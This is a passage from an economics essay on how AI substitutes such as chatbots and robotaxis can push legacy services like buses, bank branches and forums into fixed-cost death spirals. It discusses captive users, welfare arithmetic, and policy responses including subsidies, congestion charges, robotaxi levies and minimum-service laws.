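AI substitutes can spread unusually fast when people can use them on devices they already own. Anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free in its first week. Within two years, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, according to research that Ibrahim and Zaki cite. By contrast, the 3G network that made mobile banking possible took more than a decade to reach most American counties, and Waymo has to put cars on the streets of each new city.

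AI's low price is an advantage mainly in information services. A robotaxi still costs more than the bus, and Alpha charges up to $75,000 a year because it also provides buildings and adults. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia were already free, so AI attracted their users by being quicker. The low price matters more to providers than to users, because a city government can introduce a chatbot for far less than it pays the staff the chatbot might replace.

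Earlier substitutes also had limits that did not change for years. Email could replace a bank statement but not a parcel, so the Postal Service kept a growing parcel business. Chatbots, by contrast, took Stack Overflow's basic questions first and then most of the advanced ones within three years. In the models of fares and bus lines, a decline stops when only captive users, those with no alternative, remain. If the substitute keeps improving, some of them become able to leave, and the service settles again at a lower level. After several rounds, the remaining users would be fewer and harder to serve than a one-time estimate suggests.

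Legacy providers can also use AI. Houston's schools can use the same software as the private schools that compete with them, whereas a railway facing competition from lorries could not quickly become a lorry company. Stack Overflow has launched a service on which AI agents exchange and check solutions, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). AI can weaken the spiral if it makes the legacy service cheaper to run, as Miller hopes it will for buses.

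AI also depends on some of the services it replaces. Stack Overflow's answers helped to train the models that now answer programmers' questions, and Google's AI Overviews often cite Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn of a feedback loop in which AI answers reduce the visits that motivate people to write the material behind them. The existing archive will last a long time for established topics, but a programming tool released next year may have few public answers for people or models to learn from. Models may be able to work from the tool's documentation and source code instead, and then the loss of the forum would matter much less.

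## People who cannot switch, and whether society loses

About half of American adults do not use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Some could use them but do not want to, and others have no way to. A declining service can hurt both groups, but it can do far more harm to people who cannot switch.

A person is a captive user of a service when there is no substitute they can afford, operate, reach and lawfully use. Someone can be captive to one service but not another, like a blind man who banks by phone but depends on the bus. The table gives a rough number for each barrier. Most of the figures are British because regulators there ask people why they stay with older services. The main source is the *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), for which the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, interviewed about 18,000 adults. The broadband figure comes from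 *What We Know About Digital Inclusion*, a summary of the evidence by the charity Good Things Foundation.

| Barrier | Example | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Can pay the bus fare but not the robotaxi's | About 1.9 million British households struggle to afford broadband |
| Device or skill | Has never used a smartphone | 1.2 million British adults hardly use the internet |
| Disability | Cannot see or tap a screen | About 130,000 British adults pay mostly in cash partly for this reason |
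| Place | Lives outside the robotaxi's service area | 3.3 million British internet users have poor home internet, or none except on a phone |
| Need for paper, cash or a person | Has an employer who pays in cash | About 130,000 British adults pay mostly in cash partly for this reason |

Both figures of 130,000 are 5% of the 2.6 million people who, according to the FCA's survey, pay for everything or most things in cash. Each is based on about 35 people's answers, so the figures show only that the groups are small. Denmark is one of the few countries that count people with a legal right to an older service. About 270,000 Danes are exempt from the compulsory online mailbox.

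Estimates of how many people lack digital skills depend on the definition. The FCA's 1.2 million are people who never or very rarely go online, or who go online less than once a week and rate themselves as bad at it. Good Things Foundation's summary gives 7.9 million who lack basic digital skills. The charity's later release, *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age*, gives 2.2 million who depend on someone else to go online for them. The charity was campaigning for public money, but different definitions could also explain some of the gap, since someone who can read a website but not fill in a form on it could easily appear in one count and not another.

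### Barriers that fade and barriers that last

In 2017, 73% of British account holders aged 75 and over did no banking online. By 2024 the FCA put the figure at 17%. Part of that fall comes from a change in method, because the FCA could no longer adjust its sample for internet use and accepts that it probably undercounted offline people. But the figure had already dropped to 45% by early 2020, when the FCA still made that adjustment and interviewed some people at home. Deaths and 75th birthdays can't explain most of that drop in only three years, so many people must have started banking online in their late seventies or eighties.

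Some of them had little choice. About a fifth of account holders told the FCA that a branch they used regularly had closed in the year to May 2024, and 64% of that group used online or mobile banking more as a result. A barrier to switching can therefore seem to fade because the older service has gone, and the figures do not measure whether the people who switched are better off.

Price and location may also become smaller barriers if robotaxis get cheaper and reach more cities. Skill barriers can take surprisingly little help to remove. Good Things Foundation describes a man in Stockport who had struggled for a year to get healthcare online. Two hours of help got him registered with a doctor, with an appointment the next day. The charity chose a success story, though, and a person with dementia would need much more than two hours.

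Progress in getting people online has slowed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that the share of people without home internet fell by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 5%. The share was 6% in its 2026 survey, the same as a year earlier, and 83% of those people were 65 or older, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026). Ofcom's *Barriers to Household Connectivity* reports that four in five people without home internet were unlikely or certain not to get it within a year.

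People can also lose the ability to use online services. A confident internet user may lose their sight or have a stroke, and a new technology can leave behind people who had mastered the last one. *AI Adoption*, an essay from the British non-profit Connected by Data, explains how its author stopped believing that time alone would solve the problem, partly because older people will always find some new technology hard. Good Things Foundation found that 40% of British adults worry about being left behind as services move online, up from 34% in 2025.

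### Unable or unwilling

Many people who avoid a substitute say they do not want it. Among British adults without home internet, 68% told Ofcom that they were not interested or saw no need, 38% said it was too complicated and 25% cited cost. Among account holders who do not bank online, 41% told the FCA that they preferred to speak to someone, and only 13% said their internet access was limited. King's College London (2026) found that 42% of British adults deliberately limit their use of AI, mostly because of worries about privacy and security.

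These answers probably exaggerate how free the choice is. In Ofcom's survey, 82% of people without home internet said nothing would prompt them to go online, but 45% of that group had asked someone else to do something online for them in the past year.

Cash is similar. At most a fifth of heavy cash users cite disability, poor internet, wages paid in cash or having no bank account. But half mention budgeting, and 39% live in households with an income below £15,000, compared with 15% of all adults. Someone who pays in cash to avoid debt can use a card, but a mistake would cost them a lot.

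When a service gets worse, the harm is limited for people who are unwilling to switch, but not for captive users, who are unable to. Suppose a woman dislikes banking apps so much that switching to one would be as bad for her as losing $200 a year. If her branch gets worse, she cannot lose more than $200 a year, because at that point she would switch.

People may also need the human service only occasionally. Connected by Data points out that someone may have run out of data or broken their phone, or may want to deal with a person because the matter is delicate. More people therefore need the human service at some point in a year than need it all the time.

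### When the total rises and when it falls

Suppose 100,000 people use a service, and 70,000 of them switch to an AI substitute and gain $300 a year each. The 30,000 who stay lose $500 a year each because the service becomes more expensive or worse. The switchers gain $21 million and the stayers lose $15 million, so users as a group gain $6 million even though three in ten are worse off. If the stayers lose $800 each, their losses come to $24 million and users as a group lose $3 million. The gains and losses are equal when each stayer loses $700.

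The 70,000 have reason to switch in both cases because none of them bears the loss to those who stay. Whether society gains depends on that loss, which is very hard to measure. For older savers whose bank closes branches, the estimate that includes the loss of the branch is hundreds of times as large as the one based only on interest.

If the service only becomes more expensive, part of each switcher's gain is a cost shifted to the people who stay. The example fits a service with 100,000 users and fixed costs of $21.4 million a year, or $214 per person. After 70,000 people leave, the remaining 30,000 pay $714 each, which is $500 more. Each switcher gains $300, but $214 of that is their share of the fixed costs, which the people who stay now cover, so only $86 is a real improvement.

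If the service instead gets worse, the result depends on how many people switch to AI. This table assumes that each stayer's loss grows in proportion to the number of people who have left.

| People who have switched | Switchers' total gain | Loss per stayer | Stayers' total loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $9.0 million | $214 | $15.0 million | −$6.0 million |
| 50,000 | $15.0 million | $357 | $17.9 million | −$2.9 million |
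| 70,000 | $21.0 million | $500 | $15.0 million | +$6.0 million |
| 90,000 | $27.0 million | $643 | $6.4 million | +$20.6 million |

Society is worse off until 58% of users have switched. The remaining users' combined loss is greatest when half have switched, because many people still depend on a service that is already much worse. A substitute that attracts 30% of users and then stops growing does more damage here than one that attracts 90%, although the last 10,000 remaining users lose the most individually.

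The $6 million gain is based on valuing a dollar equally for everyone, but stayers are often poorer than switchers. If a dollar matters twice as much to a stayer, a common assumption when one person has half another's income, the gain becomes a loss of $9 million.

The sums also leave out unpaid help. Connected by Data argues that when people cannot manage a digital service they turn to carers, librarians and doctors' receptionists, so people still do the work but nobody counts it. If 5,000 of the people who switch each needed an hour of a relative's time every week, valued at $15 an hour, that help would be worth $3.9 million a year.

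### Is it ordinary progress?

Useful inventions often ruin older businesses. Cars put stables out of business, and hardly anyone thinks governments should have saved them. On this view, a bus network shrinks because people have found something better, and keeping it running wastes money.

That argument is good where the barriers fade quickly. If every stayer in the example could switch after five years, each would lose $2,500 in total and then share in the gains. The argument is much weaker for an 85-year-old, who may not live another five years, or for someone with a permanent disability. The stables' owners were also sellers who had taken a business risk, whereas the people who lose in a death spiral are customers, some of whom have paid taxes for the service all their lives.

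Economists usually reply by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the example they could, because if each switcher paid $214 of their $300 gain, every stayer would be as well off as before. If the stayers lost $800 each, the payment would have to be $343, which is more than the switchers gained. This test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, therefore gives the same answer as adding up everyone's gains and losses, and it does not require the winners to actually pay.

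People who don't depend on a service sometimes help pay for it. Bay Area voters, most of whom rarely or never ride transit, approved a tax that keeps the trains running. But Pakistan's solar owners and the customers who left American gas utilities shifted costs onto the people who stayed, and older savers got nothing from the people who moved to mobile banking. In these few cases, compensation for those who stayed depended on whether a government collected it.

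### Captive users whom AI could serve better

An AI substitute can give an alternative to people whom the human service served badly. A blind person can order a robotaxi by voice and travel door to door, without a driver who might refuse a guide dog. A chatbot that understands speech can help someone who cannot read a form.

Suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 stayers are people like this, and a better substitute lets them switch and gain $1,000 each. The remaining 20,000 would have to split the fixed costs and would lose about $860 each instead of $500. The net gain to society would still rise from $6 million to about $14 million. This is probably the best argument for AI in public services, but the people who remain would be worse off.

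Many people also have no decent service to lose. Streetsblog SF's *AVs Can Do More Than Just Serve People Who Can Afford A Cab*, a 2026 opinion piece, says that 45% of Americans have little or no access to adequate public transport. It also criticizes robotaxis for mostly serving small parts of big cities, where people already have several ways to get around. Robotaxis could help people in suburbs without buses, but so far they mostly don't operate there.

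### Human service as a luxury

The people who stay with a human service may be rich. If each remaining user costs more to serve, a provider may raise the price of human attention and give software to everyone who can't pay. Wealthy parents already pay Alpha School for adults as well as software. Indiana replaced its food stamp applicants' caseworkers with a call centre.

So far in transport, robotaxi passengers are more likely to have a degree, while poorer people ride the bus. This pattern could reverse if robotaxis became the cheapest way to travel.

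In a reversal of this kind, poor people would be captive to the AI substitute. The counts above would all leave them out, because they cover only people who do not use the new service. Anyone adding up the gains and losses would probably record them as willing switchers.

### Switching to something you wish did not exist

The $300 gain is right only if people who switch are better off than they were before the substitute arrived. Some may switch because the service got worse after others left, and be worse off than when they started. Suppose a bus every ten minutes was worth $1,000 a year to a rider, a robotaxi is worth $900, and the bus is worth $700 now that it comes every twenty minutes. Switching leaves the rider $200 better off than staying on the bus, but $100 worse off than before the robotaxi arrived. If 20,000 of the 70,000 switchers were like this, the total in the example would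 be a loss of $2 million instead of a gain of $6 million.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar, a product-market trap, in which many people feel pressed to use a product because others use it, although they would prefer that it did not exist. The underlying research, published as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students.

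The students said how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They knew that the researchers might later make a random offer and hold them to their answer, so they had a reason to be honest. They then answered the same question assuming that the other participants at their university would also be asked to quit. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants on their campus, including themselves, to quit together.

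| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, if everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, for the whole campus having it | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users, for the whole campus having it | −$43 | −$9 |

The average user would need to be paid $55 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. When the researchers applied the same method to map apps, where other people's use matters little, they found no such trap.

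The result for individual platforms is less clear than it looks. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two. All the participants were students, and the whole-campus question was partly hypothetical. In an earlier 2023 draft, the researchers promised to carry out the mass shutdown only if two-thirds of students at a university signed up, and participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram.

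Users said they stayed on the platforms mainly for fear of missing out, whereas a bus rider switches because the bus gets worse. The experiment therefore shows that other people's choices can trap someone, but not how often a declining service does so. The trap is also easier to miss on a bus route, because a survey of robotaxi passengers would show that they prefer the robotaxi to the bus as it is now, and few surveys compare it with the bus as it used to be.

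There are hints that AI itself may be a trap, with some people using it while wishing it did not exist. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. Ofcom found that 54% of adults use AI tools, so the users and the people who want AI gone could be entirely different people. But among people aged 18 to 24, who other studies find are among the most active users, 55% would get rid of it. If more than 45% of this age group use AI, which is likely, the two groups must overlap.

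## Who should pay the fixed costs

In the earlier fare example, the bus network loses $1,600 a day toward its fixed costs when robotaxis take 1,000 of its 10,000 daily trips. If nobody replaces that money, the agency has to run fewer buses. The city can collect the money from remaining riders, former riders, taxpayers in general or robotaxi passengers.

| Source of the money | Who pays | Effect on the loop | Main distortion |
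|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fares | Riders who stay | At an elasticity of 0.4, each loss returns as a further loss a third as large | People give up trips that would have cost the agency only $0.40 |
| Flat charge per customer | Everyone still connected | Weak until people disconnect | Light users have most reason to disconnect |
| Exit fee | People who leave | Stops if the fee replaces what they used to contribute | People stay with a service they would rather leave |
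| General taxation | Taxpayers, including non-users | Stops if the payment grows with the gap | Managers have less reason to control costs |
| Levy on the substitute | Robotaxi passengers | Weakens, because income grows as riders switch | Some passengers drive their own cars instead |

Flat charges suit services with a physical connection, such as electricity. A household that pays a flat $30 a month pays 30 cents a unit if it uses 100 units and 6 cents a unit if it uses 500. It can still avoid the charge by disconnecting, as Pakistan's factories can.

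An exit fee would make people who leave a service keep paying part of its fixed costs. For example, a bus rider who made 500 trips a year and contributed $800 towards fixed costs would still owe some of that after they stopped riding. This helps users who have no alternative, but the fee is hard to collect. A bus agency does not know who has stopped riding, whereas a gas company knows when a house disconnects. New customers may also avoid a service that charges them for leaving.

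### The case for subsidising transit

The best-known estimates come from Parry and Small's *Should Urban Transit Subsidies Be Reduced?* (2009). Subsidies then covered 29 to 89% of operating costs at the 20 largest American rail systems, and 57 to 89% at the largest bus systems. Parry and Small modelled travel by car, bus and train in Washington, Los Angeles and London. They found that when fares cover half of operating costs, cutting them further would benefit society in almost every case, after counting the cost to taxpayers.

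At rush hour, much of the benefit of lower fares comes from taking cars off congested roads. At quieter times, it comes mostly from filling empty seats or from the Mohring effect, in which more riders lead to more frequent service and shorter waits. Parry and Small therefore advise agencies short of money to be cautious about raising fares.

Transit can relieve more traffic than its small share of travel suggests, because its riders tend to travel along the most congested routes. When Los Angeles transit workers went on strike in 2003, average highway delay rose 47% (Anderson 2014, *Subways, Strikes, and Slowdowns*). Losing a tenth of riders to robotaxis would have a much smaller effect than losing all the buses and trains at once.

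Almagro, Barbieri and colleagues (2024, revised July 2026) give a newer estimate in *Optimal Urban Transportation Policy*. They used records of transit, taxi and ride-hailing trips in Chicago in January 2020, inferred car trips from phone location data, and then simulated the policies that would bring the greatest total benefit.

| Policy in Chicago | Net gain to society per week |
|---|---|
| Best fares and timetables, no budget limit | $3.44 million |
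| Best fares and timetables, with a budget limit | $0.60 million |
| Road charge of 38 cents a kilometre, transit unchanged | $3.67 million |
| Road charge and transit changes together | $6.56 million |

Without a budget limit, the city cuts fares and runs more buses and trains. Travellers gain $25.58 million a week, but the public pays for most of that. With a limit, the city can add only a little service and has to raise fares. A road charge raises enough money to remove the limit, so fares fall almost to zero and service increases by about a third. High- and low-income residents are then better off if the city returns the leftover money, while middle-income residents are worse off.

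A transit agency in a death spiral fits the second row. The case for subsidizing it is good, but most of the benefit depends on finding money outside the network.

### The case against

Subsidies can raise the cost of the service they pay for. Parry and Small cite evidence that subsidies encourage excessive pay and the use of highly skilled staff for simple tasks. Their own model leaves out these effects. If a grant of $1,600 a day led the bus network's fixed costs to rise by 5%, the increase would use up half the grant, leaving $800 a day to fill the gap.

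One suggested remedy is to pay any operator, public or private, a fixed amount per passenger mile. This rewards operators for carrying people, but the payment shrinks when riders leave, just as fare revenue does, which strengthens the death spiral. A city could avoid this by paying for each mile a bus runs and making companies compete for the contract, though the operator would then earn as much for an empty bus as for a full one.

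Estimates of the right subsidy also vary widely. Parry and Small cite Winston and Shirley (1998), who concluded that American fares should cover 84% of marginal operating costs for buses and 97% for rail.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants governments to withdraw transit subsidies. It points out that transit carries fewer than 3% of commuters in half of the 50 largest American urban areas. Its argument is strongest in those areas, because a nearly empty bus takes few cars off the road and the main reason to fund it is to serve riders who have no alternative. The argument is much weaker in New York or Chicago.

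### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025 New York has charged cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, and more for trucks. The charge should raise about $1 billion a year for transit.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, estimated its effect by comparing actual ridership with a model's forecast of ridership without it. Subway use was 6.04% above the forecast and bus use 6.4% above, or about 23 million extra subway rides and 7.7 million extra bus rides over the study period. Trips of all kinds fell by only about 2 million, which suggests that most of the drivers who gave up their cars switched to transit rather than staying home. Inside the zone, however, total trips fell by nearly 10%.

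The 6.4% bus figure is less certain than its precision suggests. The study also reports that bus use rose by 11.2% inside the zone and 8.0% outside it, and an ordinary average of the two could not be 6.4%. The study has no comparison city, so the estimate includes anything else that brought riders back in 2025 that the model failed to predict. BART's ridership also grew quickly that year without any such charge. A gain of several per cent in New York is still plausible, because driving became more expensive overnight.

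An agency in a death spiral needs both riders and money, and the congestion charge brings in both. But New York has reserved the money for subway modernisation, electric buses and other improvements. The charge does not directly pay drivers' wages, so the agency could still face a gap in its day-to-day budget.

### Taxes on ride-hailing

Chicago has the longest record of taxing a substitute for transit. In 2018 it added 15 cents to its existing fee on each Uber or Lyft ride and gave the money to the transit authority. The city expected to raise $16 million that year and $21 million in 2019, according to Planetizen's *Chicago's Innovative Ride-Hailing Tax Approved* (2017).

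A tax on the substitute weakens the death spiral only if the money reaches the public service that is losing users. In January 2020 Chicago raised its total fee on a solo ride-hail trip to or from downtown on a weekday from $0.72 to $3, and the fee on a shared trip rose to $1.25. The city estimated the revenue at $40 million and set aside part of it for better bus service.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion*, compared the weeks before and after this increase with the same weeks a year earlier. Downtown pick-ups and drop-offs fell 10.6% overall. They fell 14.7% for solo rides and rose 30.3% for rides that passengers were willing to share. That rise added few rides because fewer than a tenth of passengers had been willing to share.

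Traffic speeds rose by about 0.8%, too little to distinguish from no change. Liang and colleagues took these speeds from tracking devices on city buses, so the tax did not noticeably speed up buses either. They did not measure how many former ride-hailing passengers took transit, and the pandemic cut the study off after two months.

By January 2025, Chicago had lowered the total fee for a solo downtown rideshare trip to $2.63, extended the downtown charge to weekends and kept a $5 surcharge at the airports and two other venues, according to the City of Chicago's *Ground Transportation Tax*. Chicago Maroon's *Chicago Expands Rideshare Congestion Zone Fee to Include Hyde Park* reports that in January 2026 the city applied the $1.50 downtown charge to two larger zones, one of which includes Hyde Park. The Illinois Policy Institute opposes the increase, and its *Johnson’s “Protecting Chicago”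 budget proposes nearly $500M in tax hikes* puts the mayor's proposed version at $65 million.

New York has charged ride-hailing trips in its central zone since 2019. San Francisco taxes the fare instead, at up to 3.25% for a solo ride in a petrol car and 1.5% for a shared or electric one. Waymo's cars are electric, so the tax on a $20 robotaxi ride is 30 cents.

### Taxing robotaxis

A bill that the Washington, D.C., council was considering in July 2026 would limit the number of robotaxis and charge operators 15 cents for every mile they drive, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). The charge would apply to miles driven without passengers, which would give companies a reason to reduce them. A three-year permit would cost $6 million, compared with $5,500 in application fees for a ride-hailing company with human drivers, according to the law firm Sidley's *D.C.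 Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*.

The newsletter imajority calculates that the charges on a five-mile, $15 ride would total $1.65 if the city's existing 6% tax on ride-hailing income also applied, though Sidley says it is unclear whether it would. The total would be about $2.18 if it included empty miles at the rate Waymo drives them in California. The permit would add 27 cents a ride for a company that gives 20,000 rides a day but $5.48 for one that gives 1,000, so it would protect a large company from smaller rivals.

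In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the law professors Smith and Wansley worry that one company could come to dominate city transport. They argue that a government should charge every kind of travel for the pollution and congestion it causes. If it cannot do that, it should charge all motor vehicles, or failing that all vehicles in commercial fleets, then all automated vehicles, and only as a last resort robotaxis alone. New York's toll is close to a charge on all motor vehicles, and San Francisco's tax is close to a charge on commercial fleets. The Washington mileage charge would fall on robotaxis alone.

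Smith and Wansley prefer broad charges because a tax on robotaxis alone pushes people towards private cars. But 92% of American households have a car, and car owners resist paying more to drive. Robotaxi companies are few and already track every mile, so Smith and Wansley advise governments to start charging them before robotaxis become so popular that a charge would meet the same resistance.

Roads also have a fixed-cost problem, because electric cars use them without paying fuel tax. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* estimates that Waymo's cars drove 66.7 million miles in commercial service in California in 2025. Petrol SUVs driving the same distance would have paid over $2.7 million in fuel taxes, or about 4 cents a mile. A bill in Congress would charge every electric car a flat annual fee, so a household car would pay the same as a robotaxi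 that drives four times as far. The Eno article recommends a mileage fee for robotaxi fleets. The Vermont Legislature's *Senate Mileage Based User Fee Proposal* (2026) would apply one to ordinary cars for similar reasons.

A tax at Washington's rate of 15 cents a mile on Waymo's California driving in 2025 would have raised about $10 million, or just over 1% of the Bay Area transit agencies' annual deficits. Robotaxis did not cause those deficits. A levy on a substitute can replace what riders paid toward fixed costs before they switched to it, but it can't make up for the revenue lost when riders began to work from home.

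Cities often need a state's permission to impose fees on robotaxis. San Francisco could tax robotaxi and ride-hailing fares only after California's legislature authorized it. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). A California bill to ban local mileage charges failed in May, according to CalMatters (2026). In most of the country, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and cities control the streets, but Axios reports that robotaxis have blurred these roles.

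### Does a levy protect a worse service?

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, a tax that slows their spread could lead to more deaths. Smith and Wansley point out that crashes killed 40,901 people in the United States in 2023, and that even a modest improvement on human drivers would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. A passenger who returns to the bus because of the tax gives up little safety, since buses are already very safe, but one who drives instead may be much less safe.

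In the bus network, each trip lost to a robotaxi leaves $1.60 for other people to pay. If a third of robotaxi rides replace transit, as San Francisco's ride-hailing passengers reported for their own rides, the 1,000 lost bus trips correspond to 3,000 robotaxi rides a day. A levy of about 53 cents a ride would raise the missing $1,600, as long as it did not put many passengers off. It would also match the average cost that a robotaxi ride shifts to bus riders.

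This levy does not stop people from moving to a service that is much better for them. In the previous section's example, people who switched would still come out ahead after paying the $214 a year that they had shifted to others. Someone who gained only $150 from switching would return to the old service, and total losses would fall because the switch had cost others more than that person gained.

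Congestion can justify a further charge. Almagro and colleagues' road charge for Chicago is about 61 cents a mile, four times Washington's proposed rate, though it would be lower on quiet roads. The best objection to the Washington bill is therefore that private drivers would not pay the same charge, so a heavy tax on robotaxis would protect private cars as well as buses.

A city could also pay companies to cooperate. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) works out the smallest payments that would keep both a robotaxi company and a transit operator to a plan that suits the public. Each payment equals what the recipient could gain by abandoning the plan while the other kept to it. If a robotaxi company earned $100,000 a day under the plan and could earn $130,000 by breaking it, the city would have to offer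 it $30,000 a day. Taxpayers would pay this on top of the buses' fixed costs.

### When money ends the spiral and when it delays closure

Temporary funding can be enough after a single shock if it gets a bus line back past its tipping point. Adding service can also attract many riders. *Modeling of Mobility and Energy Policies in an Agent-Based Framework* (2026) simulates the Chicago region in 2050 and finds that about 14% more transit mileage, with faster trips, raises ridership by nearly 18%, while charging drivers without expanding transit raises it by only 2.5%.

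More money helps crowded systems in a different way. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that fairly small budget increases in New York, London and Chicago would let many routes set their timetables to shorten waits, instead of mainly to fit everyone on as they must now. Few routes losing riders to robotaxis will be that crowded.

Temporary subsidies do not work if the substitute keeps improving. If a bus network loses a tenth of its remaining trips to robotaxis every year, the city has to pay more each year to keep the fare at $2 and every bus running.

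| Year | Trips per day | Public money per day | Public money per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | $1,600 | $0.18 |
| 5 | 5,900 | $6,550 | $1.11 |
| 10 | 3,490 | $10,420 | $2.99 |

The city has stopped the spiral, but the steady decline continues. A fixed grant of $1,600 a day would cover the gap for only one year. Money taken from the repair budget, as in Philadelphia, also runs out. The 53-cent levy would keep covering the gap as long as each lost bus trip came with three robotaxi rides, because its income would grow with the gap. Even then, by the tenth year the public would pay more for each bus trip than the passenger does.

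## Minimum service, automation and planned closure

A city that pays the fixed costs of its bus network still has to decide what service to provide. It can set a minimum level of service, run the buses without drivers, use robotaxis to connect people to the trains, or help the last passengers switch to other transport and then close the network on a set date.

### Guaranteeing a minimum

Britain has a legal minimum for access to cash. A 2023 act gave the Financial Conduct Authority power to make large banks provide reasonable facilities for withdrawing and depositing cash, and the regulator's rules took effect in September 2024. Under government policy, a reasonable distance to these facilities is roughly a mile in towns and three miles in the countryside. According to Post Office's *Banking Hubs*, LINK, which runs the cash machine network, reviews an area's shops, transport links and deprivation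 when a bank announces a closure or a community asks for help. If LINK finds a significant gap, the banks must fill it promptly. The bank cannot close its branch until the replacement is open, and a new hub typically takes about a year to set up.

A hub is a shared bank branch. Post Office staff run a counter for customers of all the major banks, and each bank sends its own adviser for more complicated questions. Cash Access UK, the non-profit company that opens the hubs, reports in its *Annual Review 2024* that monthly customer numbers more than tripled in 2024, from 56,000 in January. It now lists 237 hubs and over 140 deposit services, which together serve nearly a million customers a month. Britain has about one hub for every 29 branches closed since 2015.

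Keeping cash machines in place is cheap. The LINK Consumer Council puts the subsidies at £17 million in 2025 for 3,710 machines, or about £4,600 each. The total is roughly 2p for every £100 withdrawn in Britain. 96% of people live within a reasonable distance of free cash.

The banks that own Cash Access UK share the cost of the hubs' premises and staff. Nationwide, the building society with the most branches, left the scheme because it was keeping its own branches, according to Which?'s *New banking hubs announced to help cash access*. If nine banks share the cost equally and one leaves, the others each pay 12.5% more, so the hubs could also face a small fixed-cost spiral. The legal duty limits that risk, because a bank covered by the rules has to provide access to cash whether or not it belongs to the scheme.

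The law protects cash but not face-to-face banking, according to the law firm TLT's *Access to banking services review*. The share of people living within three miles of a larger bank's branch fell from 87% in 2022 to 79.6% in 2025, according to HM Treasury. In The Independent, an editor at Which? complains that banking hubs differ in what they offer, so some customers still travel long distances. The Independent Review recommends a legal duty on large banks to find and fill such gaps, with trials in 2027 and regulation from 2028. It adds that bank customers ultimately pay for any such duty. The government has yet to define reasonable access.

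A legal minimum restores ridership only if it is set above the tipping point. The bus line with 1,250 potential passengers would need 25 buses if everyone rode, and its tipping point is 11 buses. Suppose ridership has collapsed to the low state, which fills about five buses. If the law requires 12, waits become short enough for ridership to recover, and the line returns to its high state. If the law requires eight, captive users still benefit, but riders never fill the buses and the city pays for the empty seats indefinitely.

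### A right to cash or to a person

Some laws protect the customer's choice instead of the provider's network. New York City has required shops and restaurants to accept cash since 2020, with fines of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. A business can refuse cash if it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card without a fee.

European Union data protection law limits decisions made entirely by software when they have legal or similarly serious effects, and regulators can fine companies that break it up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. If software rejects a man's loan application, he can usually ask for a person to review the decision. But this right covers only the decision, so he cannot use it to insist on applying at a counter.

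Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 is closer to what captive users need. Large companies must let callers speak to a person and answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The time limit matters because a right to speak to a person does little good if nobody answers, as happened to food stamp applicants in Indiana. Companies had a year to adapt, so the law's effects are still unknown.

Such a right may cost less than providers fear. In the earlier example of an office with 100 calls a day, a chatbot takes the 70 routine calls and staff spend 600 minutes on the other 30. If a tenth of the routine callers insist on a person, staff spend another 35 minutes, or 6% more. Denmark's exemption from its online mailbox covers only about 5% of adults. But the cost per person can still be high when the right requires a building in every town.

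### Automating the legacy service

Automation makes each train or bus cheaper to run, and so narrows the gap between costs and income. It works well on metro lines. Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2002, and operates all night. Paris converted Line 1 between 2011 and 2012 while keeping it open, and cut the shortest interval between trains from 105 seconds to 85. The operator later converted Line 4 for more than €400 million.

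Copenhagen's driverless night trains are a better guide to preventing a death spiral than the Paris conversions, which mainly added capacity on crowded lines. Cancelling a driverless train saves much less than cancelling one with a driver, so an agency short of money has less reason to cut its late service.

Bus automation is further behind. From May 2023 a self-driving bus carried passengers between Fife and Edinburgh in Scotland, with a safety driver and a second member of staff on board. It therefore needed more staff than an ordinary bus, and the operator ended the service in early 2025 because too few people used it. The service is weak evidence about how a bus with no staff would do, since passengers had no reason to prefer this one to an ordinary bus.

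How much a driverless bus would save depends on the driver's share of the cost. Miller puts this at about 60% for North American transit agencies. The share is lower for small vans, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *District 4 Community Shuttle Study* (2026). In four American cities with on-demand vans, drivers earn $22 to $25 an hour, while the service costs $53 to $89 an hour. Wages are therefore 27% to 45% of the cost, before benefits and training.

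Suppose a driverless bus trip costs 40% less than one with a driver, including sensors and remote staff. The city could then run 67% more trips for the same money. Suppose also that robotaxis have cut ridership on the original bus route from 5,000 to 4,000. If ridership rises by 0.45% for each 1% more service, as the National Academies found, the extra trips would bring it back to about 5,000. The 0.45% figure is based on much smaller changes in service, so the real gain could easily be half as large. There would be no gain if the city kept its timetable and spent the savings on something else, as a city with a budget deficit is likely to do.

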